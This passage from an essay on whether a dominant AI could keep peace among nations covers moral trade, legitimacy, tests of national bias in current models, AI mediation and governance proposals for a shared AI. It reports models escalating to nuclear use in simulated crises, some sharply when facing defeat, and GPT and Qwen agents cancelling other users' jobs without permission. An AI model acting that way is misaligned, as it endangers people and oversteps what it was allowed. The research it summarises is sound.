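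The terms of the deal also depend on each side's power. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, they would expect 80 from the race and would refuse a compromise worth 60. The welfarists would expect only 20, so both sides might accept a deal worth 85 to the ecologists and 30 to the welfarists. Tomasik accepts that such bargains follow "might makes right". If a dominant AI made fighting impossible, it would have to replace these odds with some other starting point for bargaining, as it would under Nash's formula.

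Moorhouse and MacAskill find compromise more promising than convergence. They expect superintelligent AI to make compromise much easier, since the AI could find deals that no diplomat would think of and write contracts that nobody could break. Ord sees a lack of trust as the main practical obstacle to moral trade, and an AI that could check whether both sides were keeping their promises would remove part of this obstacle.

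### Where moral trade fails

If two sides want exactly opposite things, every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. In Tomasik's example, no compromise could then give both sides more than 50. They would still benefit from not fighting, but their different values would bring no further gain.

Competition for rank also makes agreement difficult, because two states cannot both have the strongest navy or be the leading power in their region. Greater wealth does not help, because each can spend it on more ships. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people in a civilisation spread over many galaxies might still want more giant works of art than their rivals have.

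Similar values can make trade harder too. Suppose Annie and Bob both care most about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares most about the environment. Annie can probably make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, because she and Bob want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Similarly, two nations that share a religious tradition may find it harder to divide a holy city than two nations that have little in common.

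Trade also creates opportunities for extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob pays her. Bob may then be worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether he pays or not. A government could similarly threaten to persecute a minority that its neighbour wants to protect. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even a few threats, if carried out, could outweigh the gains from trade, because many moral views give bad outcomes more weight than good ones.

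A dominant AI could forbid threats, but it would have to distinguish them from honest offers. Ord observes that someone indifferent to animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. To detect this, the AI would need to determine what he would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. It would face the same problem with a government that passed a harsh law and then offered to repeal it in return for aid. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

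### Permanent disagreement

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some moral conflicts have no solution that reflection could discover. In his view, called value pluralism, there are several real values, such as liberty and equality, that can conflict and that no single scale can rank. A society that gives up some liberty for more equality, or some equality for more liberty, loses something valuable. Not every choice is acceptable, but two nations may choose differently without either being mistaken, so a more intelligent judge would not necessarily find a single right answer.

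*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that people have many inconsistent values because different situations call for different ones, and that a superintelligence would also need several values to cope with an unpredictable world. If either argument is right, a dominant AI could still choose between two nations' values, but it could not truthfully say that the losing nation would have made the same choice if it were wiser.

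The political philosopher John Rawls thought that people could live under common rules without settling such questions. He described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political rules for their own moral reasons. A believer may support religious freedom because they think forced faith is worthless, while an atheist may support it because they think the state should not judge beliefs. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only because it is useful.

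A dominant AI could enforce such a truce and give states a lasting peace without any moral agreement. But the states would also have to accept the AI itself. A nation that obeyed it only out of self-interest might regard it as an occupying army too strong to fight.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reviews several theories that suggest an AI would not have a right to be obeyed, even if it made excellent decisions. Rawls held that governments must justify their power with reasons that citizens can understand, and a superintelligence's reasons might be too complicated for anyone to follow. David Estlund pointed out that knowing more than other people does not make someone their boss. Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to such an AI. He thought an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People need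 not understand its reasoning if they can judge its record. An AI that had prevented war for 30 years might pass this test, but only if people could still find out for themselves what it had done.

People may not accept an AI system just because it has a good record. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people regard power as rightful when institutions that represent them make and revise the rules, not merely when a system works well.

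*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives two separate reasons why accurate prediction cannot replace participation. If so, an AI could not avoid this problem by predicting what those institutions would decide, even if it worked out what every parliament would agree to after ten years of negotiation and imposed the result immediately. A system is "solipsistic" in the paper's sense if its developers build it as if the rest of the world would not react to it.

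One reason is that an AI's predictions would be limited, because people change their behaviour when they know an AI is forecasting it, and there is no historical data about a world with such a powerful system. Trivedi and colleagues compare this to financial markets, where models have improved for decades but long-term forecasts are still unreliable because traders respond to them.

Their other reason would apply even if the AI's predictions were perfect. People need to be able to contribute what they know, challenge decisions and demand explanations. They also form many of their preferences while taking part, so an AI that satisfied their predicted wishes would also shape those wishes. In the example, the ten years of negotiation might have changed what each nation wanted and made it more willing to accept the result.

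Trivedi and colleagues also make the practical claim that people who regard an arrangement as illegitimate will resist it, evade it or withdraw until it stops working. This is a serious problem for most institutions but less so for a dominant AI, which nobody can successfully resist. Leibo and colleagues note that coercion, self-interest and habit can also hold a society together, citing the American government forcing states to desegregate after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. So a dominant AI could probably keep the peace without consent, but it would need more surveillance and force, and people who objected would have no way to leave.

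### Enforcing only a few rules

Supporters of a dominant AI can reply that it would need much less consent if it decided very little. It could forbid wars of conquest and a few kinds of weapons, and leave religion, family law, taxes and almost everything else to each nation. Yudkowsky similarly hoped that humanity would choose a small set of background rules that everyone could learn, rather than have an AI arrange every detail of people's lives. Nations with very different values might reach an overlapping consensus, in which each supports such rules for its own reasons.

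*Position* (2026) proposes a similar minimum for AI systems themselves. Its "floor" consists of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which the paper argues almost any set of goals needs to succeed. Above this floor, people can pursue different values. The floor would also forbid an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated wishes from telling a kind lie, even if it predicted that wiser humans would approve.

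Leibo and colleagues doubt that any set of rules can be neutral. They use Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, the detailed customs and ideals of a particular culture, and "thin" morality, general principles such as fairness and the prevention of harm. They argue that people who write thin rules always bring in assumptions from their own thick morality. Anyone writing a rule against harm, for example, has to decide whether insulting a prophet is harmful. Many cultures rank sacred values above even survival.

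A short list of rules may grow. Rost expects constant pressure to expand the powers of a superintelligent authority, because it would be better than any human institution at whatever task came next. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also warns that perfect enforcement could obstruct efforts to reform the law. If an AI had prevented every use of force in the eighteenth century, it would have stopped many conquests, but also the revolt of the enslaved people of Haiti.

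Despite these objections, governments might accept a few basic rules more easily than a complete moral code. Most governments already say they oppose wars of conquest. But some of the disputes most likely to cause a war are about what the basic rules should be.

### A territory that two states consider sacred

Suppose two states claim the same land, and each considers it sacred or an inseparable part of the nation. An AI could establish who built the temples, who expelled whom and what the present inhabitants want. But both states could accept its account of the past and still want the land.

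Yudkowsky writes that the initial design of his system would not mention whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine. France and Germany no longer dispute the region, which shows that such claims can fade without either country having to convince the other that its historical claim was correct. But this happened only after two world wars.

Dividing a holy land might be worse for both sides than fighting over it. Suppose each state values the whole territory at 100 but half of it at only 25, because division would take away most of its meaning. If each has an even chance of winning the whole territory in a war, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each, then fighting is worth 40 to each on average, compared with 25 for dividing the land. Tomasik notes that people with preferences like these may prefer a gamble to a compromise, though he thinks such preferences are rare.

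A better deal would give each state something different. One might have sovereignty while the other had control of the shrines and guaranteed access to them. This could work if one cared more about government and the other about worship, but not if both insisted on flying their flag there. Offering money could make matters worse. Tomasik reports that people seem less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money, but more willing when the other side also gives up something sacred. A formal admission of a past wrong might therefore achieve more than a large payment.

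If an AI banned only the use of force, whichever state held disputed land would keep it. The other state would lose its only means of taking the land and would hardly regard the rule as neutral. China, for example, claims Taiwan as an inseparable part of its territory, and the threat of invasion is one reason Taiwan has not formally declared independence. If the AI removed that threat and did nothing else, Taiwan could declare independence safely, and China would see this as a ruling against it. If the AI also banned such a declaration, it would be ruling against the people in Taiwan who want one. It could instead allow only changes that both sides agreed to, which would prevent a war and might leave the question open for generations. But China would then have to accept that unification requires Taiwan's consent, which it disputes.

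### Do individual rights bind every government?

Some governments hold that everyone has certain rights, such as the right to change religion or criticise their rulers, whatever the law of their country says. Others think each nation should decide which rights to grant. An AI would side with the first group if it enforced these rights everywhere and with the second if it left the matter to each nation, so a short list of rules cannot be neutral in this dispute.

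Extrapolating people's wishes would not be neutral either, because the AI would consult individuals instead of governments. But it still might not satisfy people who think rights exist to protect individuals from majorities. Yudkowsky admits that his method risks a tyranny of the extrapolated majority, and he would let that majority decide how far to protect individuals from it.

Trends in the World Values Survey give some reason to expect more agreement about rights. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that liberal values may have spread because they helped industrial and post-industrial economies succeed. If AI does most of the work, governments may depend less on free and educated citizens, and the spread of liberal values could stop or reverse.

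Governments can also bargain over rights, for example by releasing political prisoners in return for access to a market. But this gives a government a reason to arrest more people, so that it has more prisoners to trade. The prisoners have no part in the deal, and Ord stresses that a moral trade is sure to be an improvement only in the view of those who make it.

Nations might still agree on a few rights. Leibo and colleagues observe that many people condemn extreme acts such as war crimes, even if that condemnation is a product of history rather than a timeless truth. Rawls's later list of rights that bind all peoples was short, and included freedom from slavery and protection from genocide. An AI could also guarantee everyone the right to leave their country. Nations could then keep very different laws, and fewer people would have to live under laws they hated. But other countries would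 have to admit those who left, and the AI would have to overrule any government that tried to keep its citizens in. Such a government might well fear that the AI would go on to enforce other rights, and it would have no way to stop the AI.

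## What experiments with current AI show about neutrality and mediation

Hostile nations would accept an AI's rulings more willingly if they believed it was impartial. Nobody can test a dominant AI yet, but researchers have tested whether current models take sides between countries, help people settle disputes and show restraint in a crisis. These tests can help identify problems that greater intelligence would not remove, such as the influence of whoever trains the model, but they are poor evidence about how capable a future system would be.

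### Do models favour the countries that made them?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models from eight countries describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model answered a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" and then, in a new conversation, rated how favourable its own description was. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

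Developers usually train a model first on a huge amount of text and then to answer questions the way they want. To find out which stage creates national bias, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after the second stage. In one of their scenarios, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, that country shoots it down, and the model has to say which country acted more justifiably. Before the second stage, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 clearly favoured China, by odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models had moved against China and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it, but with a sample this small, chance alone would produce a pattern this lopsided about one time in eight.

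If the second stage does create the bias, developers could remove it or add it on purpose. The same would be true of a much stronger system, since its developers would still have to train it to behave as they wanted. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations already require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models.

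A model's home country poorly predicts its positions on some other questions. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the texts of 5,555 resolutions that divided the UN General Assembly between 1946 and 2025, and asked them to support, oppose or abstain based on the content alone. Chupilkin placed the models on the same scale as the states, using a standard method for comparing voting records. On votes since 2001, all four models were further from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council, although three of them are American. The Chinese model, DeepSeek, was closest to France. GPT-5 supported 96% of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported them, compared with 36% for DeepSeek.

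This doesn't mean that GPT-5 takes China's side. Many resolutions declare principles that are hard to object to, such as the right to food, which passed by 187 votes to two. Governments also consider what a resolution would commit them to and who would benefit. Fifty states opposed a resolution against an arms race in space that welcomed a draft treaty written by China and Russia, but all four models supported it. An AI that judged proposals mainly by their wording would favour whichever state was best at drafting them.

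The same four model families responded quite differently when they were told who supported a proposal. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked them to score two technical policies from 0 to 100: a shared digital platform for customs and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the power supporting the policy varied.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
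|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |

DeepSeek seemed even-handed until Chupilkin asked it to justify each score. Its average score then fell to 61.5 for China and 47.8 for Russia, while the United States averaged 74.8. Each average comes from only 20 answers, but many of the differences are large. Some distrust may be reasonable, because a state that helps to run a cyber reporting system might misuse what it learns. However, the models marked policies down without being asked to consider this risk, and nobody could have seen why from the scores alone. A stronger AI might judge the risks better, but a government whose proposals always scored lower would have no way to tell whether the AI was judging them well or was prejudiced.

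### The same question in different languages

Two governments that consult the same AI may also get different answers because they ask in different languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three recent models how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, half of them pro-Russian and half pro-Ukrainian. The models gave 67,200 scores across 112 languages. They agreed more with the Ukrainian side in every language, by about 70 points in Ukrainian, 45 in Russian and 27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. In countries whose languages produced answers less favourable to Ukraine, people tended to like Russia more and governments tended to give Ukraine less aid.

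Even a gap of zero would not have made the models fair, because one side in a war may be right. The more serious problem for a mediator is that Russian and Ukrainian officials would get noticeably different assessments of the same war.

Disputes that involve China show the same effect. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the models each statement about American-Chinese tensions along with its reverse, so that a model that agreed with everything would not look biased. All 11 models, including the American ones, leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English. On Taiwan's sovereignty, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions in the two languages. GPT-5.2 was one of two models with perfect scores in both. But a perfect score does not prove neutrality. Every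 Chinese model failed this benchmark, and the Chinese government would presumably dispute how the answers were scored as well as the answers themselves.

A stronger AI could probably avoid these inconsistencies by working out one answer and translating it. Its developers would then have to choose that answer, and they could no longer please both sides by unintentionally giving them different ones.

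States can also influence models from outside, through the text they learn from. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies of how government-controlled media do this. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across many countries, models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of places with less media freedom, though this comparison cannot prove that media control is the cause. Waight and colleagues warn that states now have a stronger incentive to control the media. That incentive would be far greater if a model were going to rule on their borders. A superintelligence might recognise propaganda more easily, but it would still have to learn about many disputes from records written by governments with a stake in them.

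### How models value lives and power

An AI that shared out vaccines or decided which of two cities to defend would have to compare lives in different countries. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure how models do this. They had models make many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. For each country they fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives and a and b describe how much the model values them. The model values two groups equally when their curves give the same U. By this measure, GPT-4o valued American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

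No American government would knowingly submit to a ruler with those values. But the measured exchange rates depend on what the model is doing when it has to choose. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of measurement on five other models while varying the task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between tasks. If 10 lives in one country equalled 20 in another during one task, they might equal 50 or 8 during the next.

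It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared the quality of work in 8,400 pairs. In each pair, one piece served an outcome the model had rated highly and the other served an outcome it had rated lower. The model's preferences, including those about lives in different countries, made no clear difference to the quality of its work.

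Current models therefore seem to lack a settled ranking of nations that guides their behaviour. This is only mildly reassuring about a stronger system, because Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more coherent as models became larger. An AI that governed for decades would also need some consistent way to choose between nations.

Models might also affect the balance of power by helping some users and refusing others. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, with requests from users who wanted to gain power or reduce someone else's. The models refused 3% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to weaken someone else and 24% of requests to take power from someone else. Both American and Chinese models were slightly more likely to help others take power from the United States than to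 help Americans take power from others. When the user and the target came from opposite sides of the rivalry between the United States and China, swapping them changed refusal rates by less than two percentage points.

Refusals rose to 41% when the user wanted to take power from a whole society, but the models still helped with more than half of these requests. None of the requests mentioned illegal or violent methods, so some of this help may have been harmless. Even so, the result shows that a model can treat nations almost equally and still help whoever wants to dominate one of them.

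### Mediation and public trust

Before a dominant AI imposed a settlement, it could try to help the parties reach their own. The best-known early test of an AI mediator is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive political questions. One AI model drafted several statements for the group, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule chose the winner. The members then criticised it, and the machine wrote a new version. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved somewhat closer together. But they only had to endorse a statement, not give up land or money.

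*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared disputes that participants argued out with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the novices at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trade-offs. There was weaker evidence that it helped people find better deals when the dispute left room for them. The human mediators were novices, though, and an experienced diplomat might do much better.

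In *CC-Mediation* (2026), which covers conflicts between people from different cultures, models chose the right moment to intervene in less than a third of cases. Further training on good examples improved their timing, so this weakness may not last. The system described in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) has a practical advantage over a single human mediator because it can talk privately with every party at once to prepare them for a meeting.

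That system prepared people for a conflict between roommates, and *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) used arguments from Reddit. A quarrel between states is harder to mediate because the negotiators answer to people who are not in the room. The mediator also has to predict what each government would accept, and current models make systematic mistakes here. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) found that when models simulated votes on 66 resolutions that the UN had not adopted, they overestimated support from Britain, France and the United States.

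Better mediation could help with two of Fearon's obstacles to peace, secrecy and prizes that seem impossible to divide, because a trusted mediator can learn what each side would settle for without telling the other and can suggest trades. Only an AI with power could also enforce the deal, but that power could make it a worse mediator. A government can safely tell a powerless mediator the least it would accept, but would be foolish to tell a powerful AI, which could then impose exactly those terms.

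In a 2021 survey by Spain's IE University, about half of Europeans and 75% of Chinese respondents liked the idea of replacing some of their members of parliament with an AI, while 60% of Americans and 69% of Britons opposed it. The survey predates ChatGPT, so few respondents had much experience with systems like it. It also asked about an AI in their own country's parliament. People who distrust their own politicians might welcome that but still refuse to be ruled by an AI that a rival country had trained, or that gave the rival's citizens an equal say.

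### How models behave in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Their makers have since released more capable models. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action that could differ from what it had announced. The two sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

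In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when they were losing. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

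GPT-5.2's behaviour also showed that restraint in one setting may not carry over to another. In games without a deadline, it was usually restrained and lost every game it played against another model. When the game had a fixed end and GPT-5.2 faced certain defeat, it escalated sharply, used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. Payne suspects that the model's training had taught it to avoid violence, but only up to a point.

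Some features of the game encouraged aggression. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them fond of risk, and told some players that their opportunity might never come again. No real lives were at stake. Payne did not have humans play the same games for comparison, but he cites earlier research in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

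Models were much more cautious when they gave advice on single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended either threatening to use them or using them. The large difference from Payne's results suggests that a model's restraint depends heavily on its role and on whether a crisis builds over many turns.

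The advice also depended on which country was asking. In otherwise identical situations, the models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time to North Korea, 20% to Pakistan and 10% to the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, since the countries have different nuclear strategies. Pakistan, for example, threatens to use nuclear weapons early to deter an invasion. China has promised never to use them first, and a quarter of the answers the researchers examined for China mentioned that promise.

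Inconsistency is harder to excuse, because states would obey an enforcer more readily if they could predict what it would do. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An enforcer's operators could ask it each question many times and follow the most common answer, but this would help little when the answers were almost evenly split.

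Payne's results are evidence against letting rival states leave crises to their own AIs, because each model fought for its side and none gave way. They are weaker evidence about a dominant AI, which would have no equal opponent to fear. But restraint that disappears when defeat is near would also be dangerous in a peacekeeping AI if it were ever about to lose its dominance.

### One agent for everyone, or one each?

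Some evidence suggests that a single AI can serve a group better than several AIs that each serve one person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where people had to share something scarce. The scenarios involved researchers sharing a computing budget, patients sharing a clinic's full calendar, programmers sharing a software release queue, and groups making a joint booking or food order. In some runs, one AI agent acted for everybody, while in others each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another.

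The single agent did better than the teams in all four settings. When people arranged a joint order or booking, it honoured one person's special request about twice as often. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in the other three settings. For the budget and the queue, the figures are percentages of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

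| Shared resource | Separate agents | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | Better than one agent for 4 or 8 users, but not for 16 |
| Software release queue | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

The causes varied. In the largest teams that shared a computing budget, most agents did nothing. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results, so a good total can hide unfair treatment. When agents arranged a joint order, one of them often placed it before reading the others' messages.

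The remedies matter as much as the original result, because most of them left each person with their own agent. In the computing experiment, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader and told it to rank jobs by value. Groups of four and eight users then did better than they had with a single agent, even when the leader could only give advice. Opus 5 agents sharing the release queue did about as well without a leader once they all knew the order of priority. At the clinic, better instructions were enough. For joint orders, 73% of the runs that had previously failed with Opus 5 succeeded when agents were required to read their messages first, compared with about 46% when the runs were repeated unchanged. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order barely helped.

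These results suggest that several AIs may need central coordination, including shared priorities, reliable communication and sometimes an adviser, but not necessarily one system that rules the others. But nations would be harder to coordinate. The users in these experiments wanted different things but were not enemies, and their agents had little reason to fear that someone else's success would later be used against them. A state might ignore an adviser's ranking if following it would make a rival stronger.

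The experiments also left out the hardest part of a dominant AI's work, which would be dealing with nations that disagree about priorities. Paliskara and colleagues decided in advance how valuable each computing job was and scored the agents by that standard, so the single agent could do well by working out these priorities from what the users had told it.

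## Who would control a single dominant AI?

Researchers could set the priorities in experiments on shared resources, but nations would not leave a dominant AI's priorities to someone else. According to premise 5, people could keep the AI to its task, but first they would have to agree on who defines the task and trust those people not to redefine it for their own benefit.

Any arrangement for a single dominant AI has to specify who sets its goals, who can change them, who can switch it off, which countries may leave, and how members check that it serves them all. The answers depend mainly on whether one state or alliance controls the AI, many states control it together, or the AI rules by itself.

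### One state or alliance in charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that democracies should lead in AI in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, so the survival of the free world depends on staying ahead of China. In *The Project*, he predicts that the American government will take charge, because company bosses cannot provide "a sane chain of command" for such a weapon. The government would lead a coalition of democracies to win the race and then stop the technology from spreading to everyone else.

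Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar plan that year in "Machines of Loving Grace". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his hope that democracies could achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei argued that controls on chip exports could produce a unipolar world led by the United States and its allies, at least for a while. A year later he still wanted democracies to lead, but warned that they could turn AI against their own citizens and called for firm limits on using it for domestic surveillance and propaganda. Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in the outcome. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched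 an AI investment fund alongside his essays.

The strongest reason to want democracies to lead in AI is that their leaders answer to voters, courts and a free press, but those checks may not apply to a secret project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work.) In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controlling America's superintelligence. Its members wonder whether the AI should serve all humans or only Americans, and mostly avoid answering.

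Foreigners would have even less protection. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so a purely American project would leave the other 96% with no say in the AI's goals and no way to turn it off. They also couldn't withdraw from the project, because they would never have been members. A coalition might promise to respect their independence and share its wealth, but this would be another commitment problem. China would have good reason to regard such a project as an attempt at conquest, whatever the project's leaders intended. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that treating AI as a matter of national survival helps create the dangerous rivalry that Aschenbrenner says he is only describing.

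Supporters can reply that somebody will probably win the race, and that an elected government would be a less dangerous winner than a dictatorship. This is a good reason for Americans to prefer an American victory, but it gives the Chinese government, or even the Indian one, little reason to accept that outcome.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to give up a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread the plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have their own to respond with.

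Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, then discuss control.

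Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own nuclear programme while America kept its bombs. Under Gromyko's, America would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, which it was. The Soviet government also expected America and its friends to outvote it in the new authority, where it would have had no veto. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not succeed without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

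The plan might have failed even on different terms, since Stalin badly wanted his own bomb. But its failure suggests that a joint AI project would be easier to agree on before anyone has a monopoly. The leader would have less to give up, and its rivals would not have to stop work while the leader remained armed.

### Three proposals for sharing an AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest modern equivalent to the Baruch Plan. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Kokotajlo and colleagues say GPT-4 required. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban, and countries that did not join could not buy advanced chips. MAGIC's laboratory might be in a neutral place such as Singapore. It would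 begin with systems no more capable than existing ones and stop whenever it could not prove that its systems were safe.

Any country could join MAGIC and share its benefits, which would probably start with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. But Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that only some members might take part in the most sensitive research. They describe how to create a monopoly on advanced AI, but offer no voting rule or other way for members to decide what to do with it. They also set aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

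Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models such a project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important for making advanced chips. Taiwan is at least as important, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

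The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would encrypt its models and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use a stolen copy unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock it. Countries that did not join would still get a share of the profits and access to some of the AI, as long as they attacked no member and did not train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without permission. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

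Bostrom would rather use an ordinary company, because company law and property rights already exist and many powerful people want to protect them. In his "Open Global Investment" model, people and governments everywhere could buy shares in one or more AI companies, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The single-company version, in which governments would help the company stay ahead of its competitors, is the one that could produce a dominant AI. Foreign investors would share the company's profits and have some influence over it, so they might be less inclined to sabotage it or race against it.

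| Question | MAGIC | New Intelsat | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets and changes the goals? | The members, but the proposal has no voting rule | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders | The company, within the host country's laws |
| Who can switch the AI off? | The laboratory, if it cannot prove that its work is safe | The founders' leaders | The host government, and perhaps several foreign governments acting together |
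| Who may leave? | Countries can stay out but lose access to advanced chips | Countries can stay out but lose AI-related trade if they train powerful models of their own | Shareholders can sell, but their countries still have to live with the AI |
| How do members check? | They verify one another's bans on outside training | Each founder holds part of the encrypted model | Through shareholder votes, the board and the courts |

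Most of these checks would show whether someone had stolen the AI or built a rival, but they would be much less help in judging whether the AI treated every member fairly.

### Who would have the votes?

The original Intelsat gave the United States a great deal of power. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), votes depended on use of the system, and the United States began in 1964 with 60.1%. Its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least one European ally. For some decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them forever.

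In Forethought's proposed AI project, the United States would have 52% of the shares and votes, and the other founders would have 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it in equal portions and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

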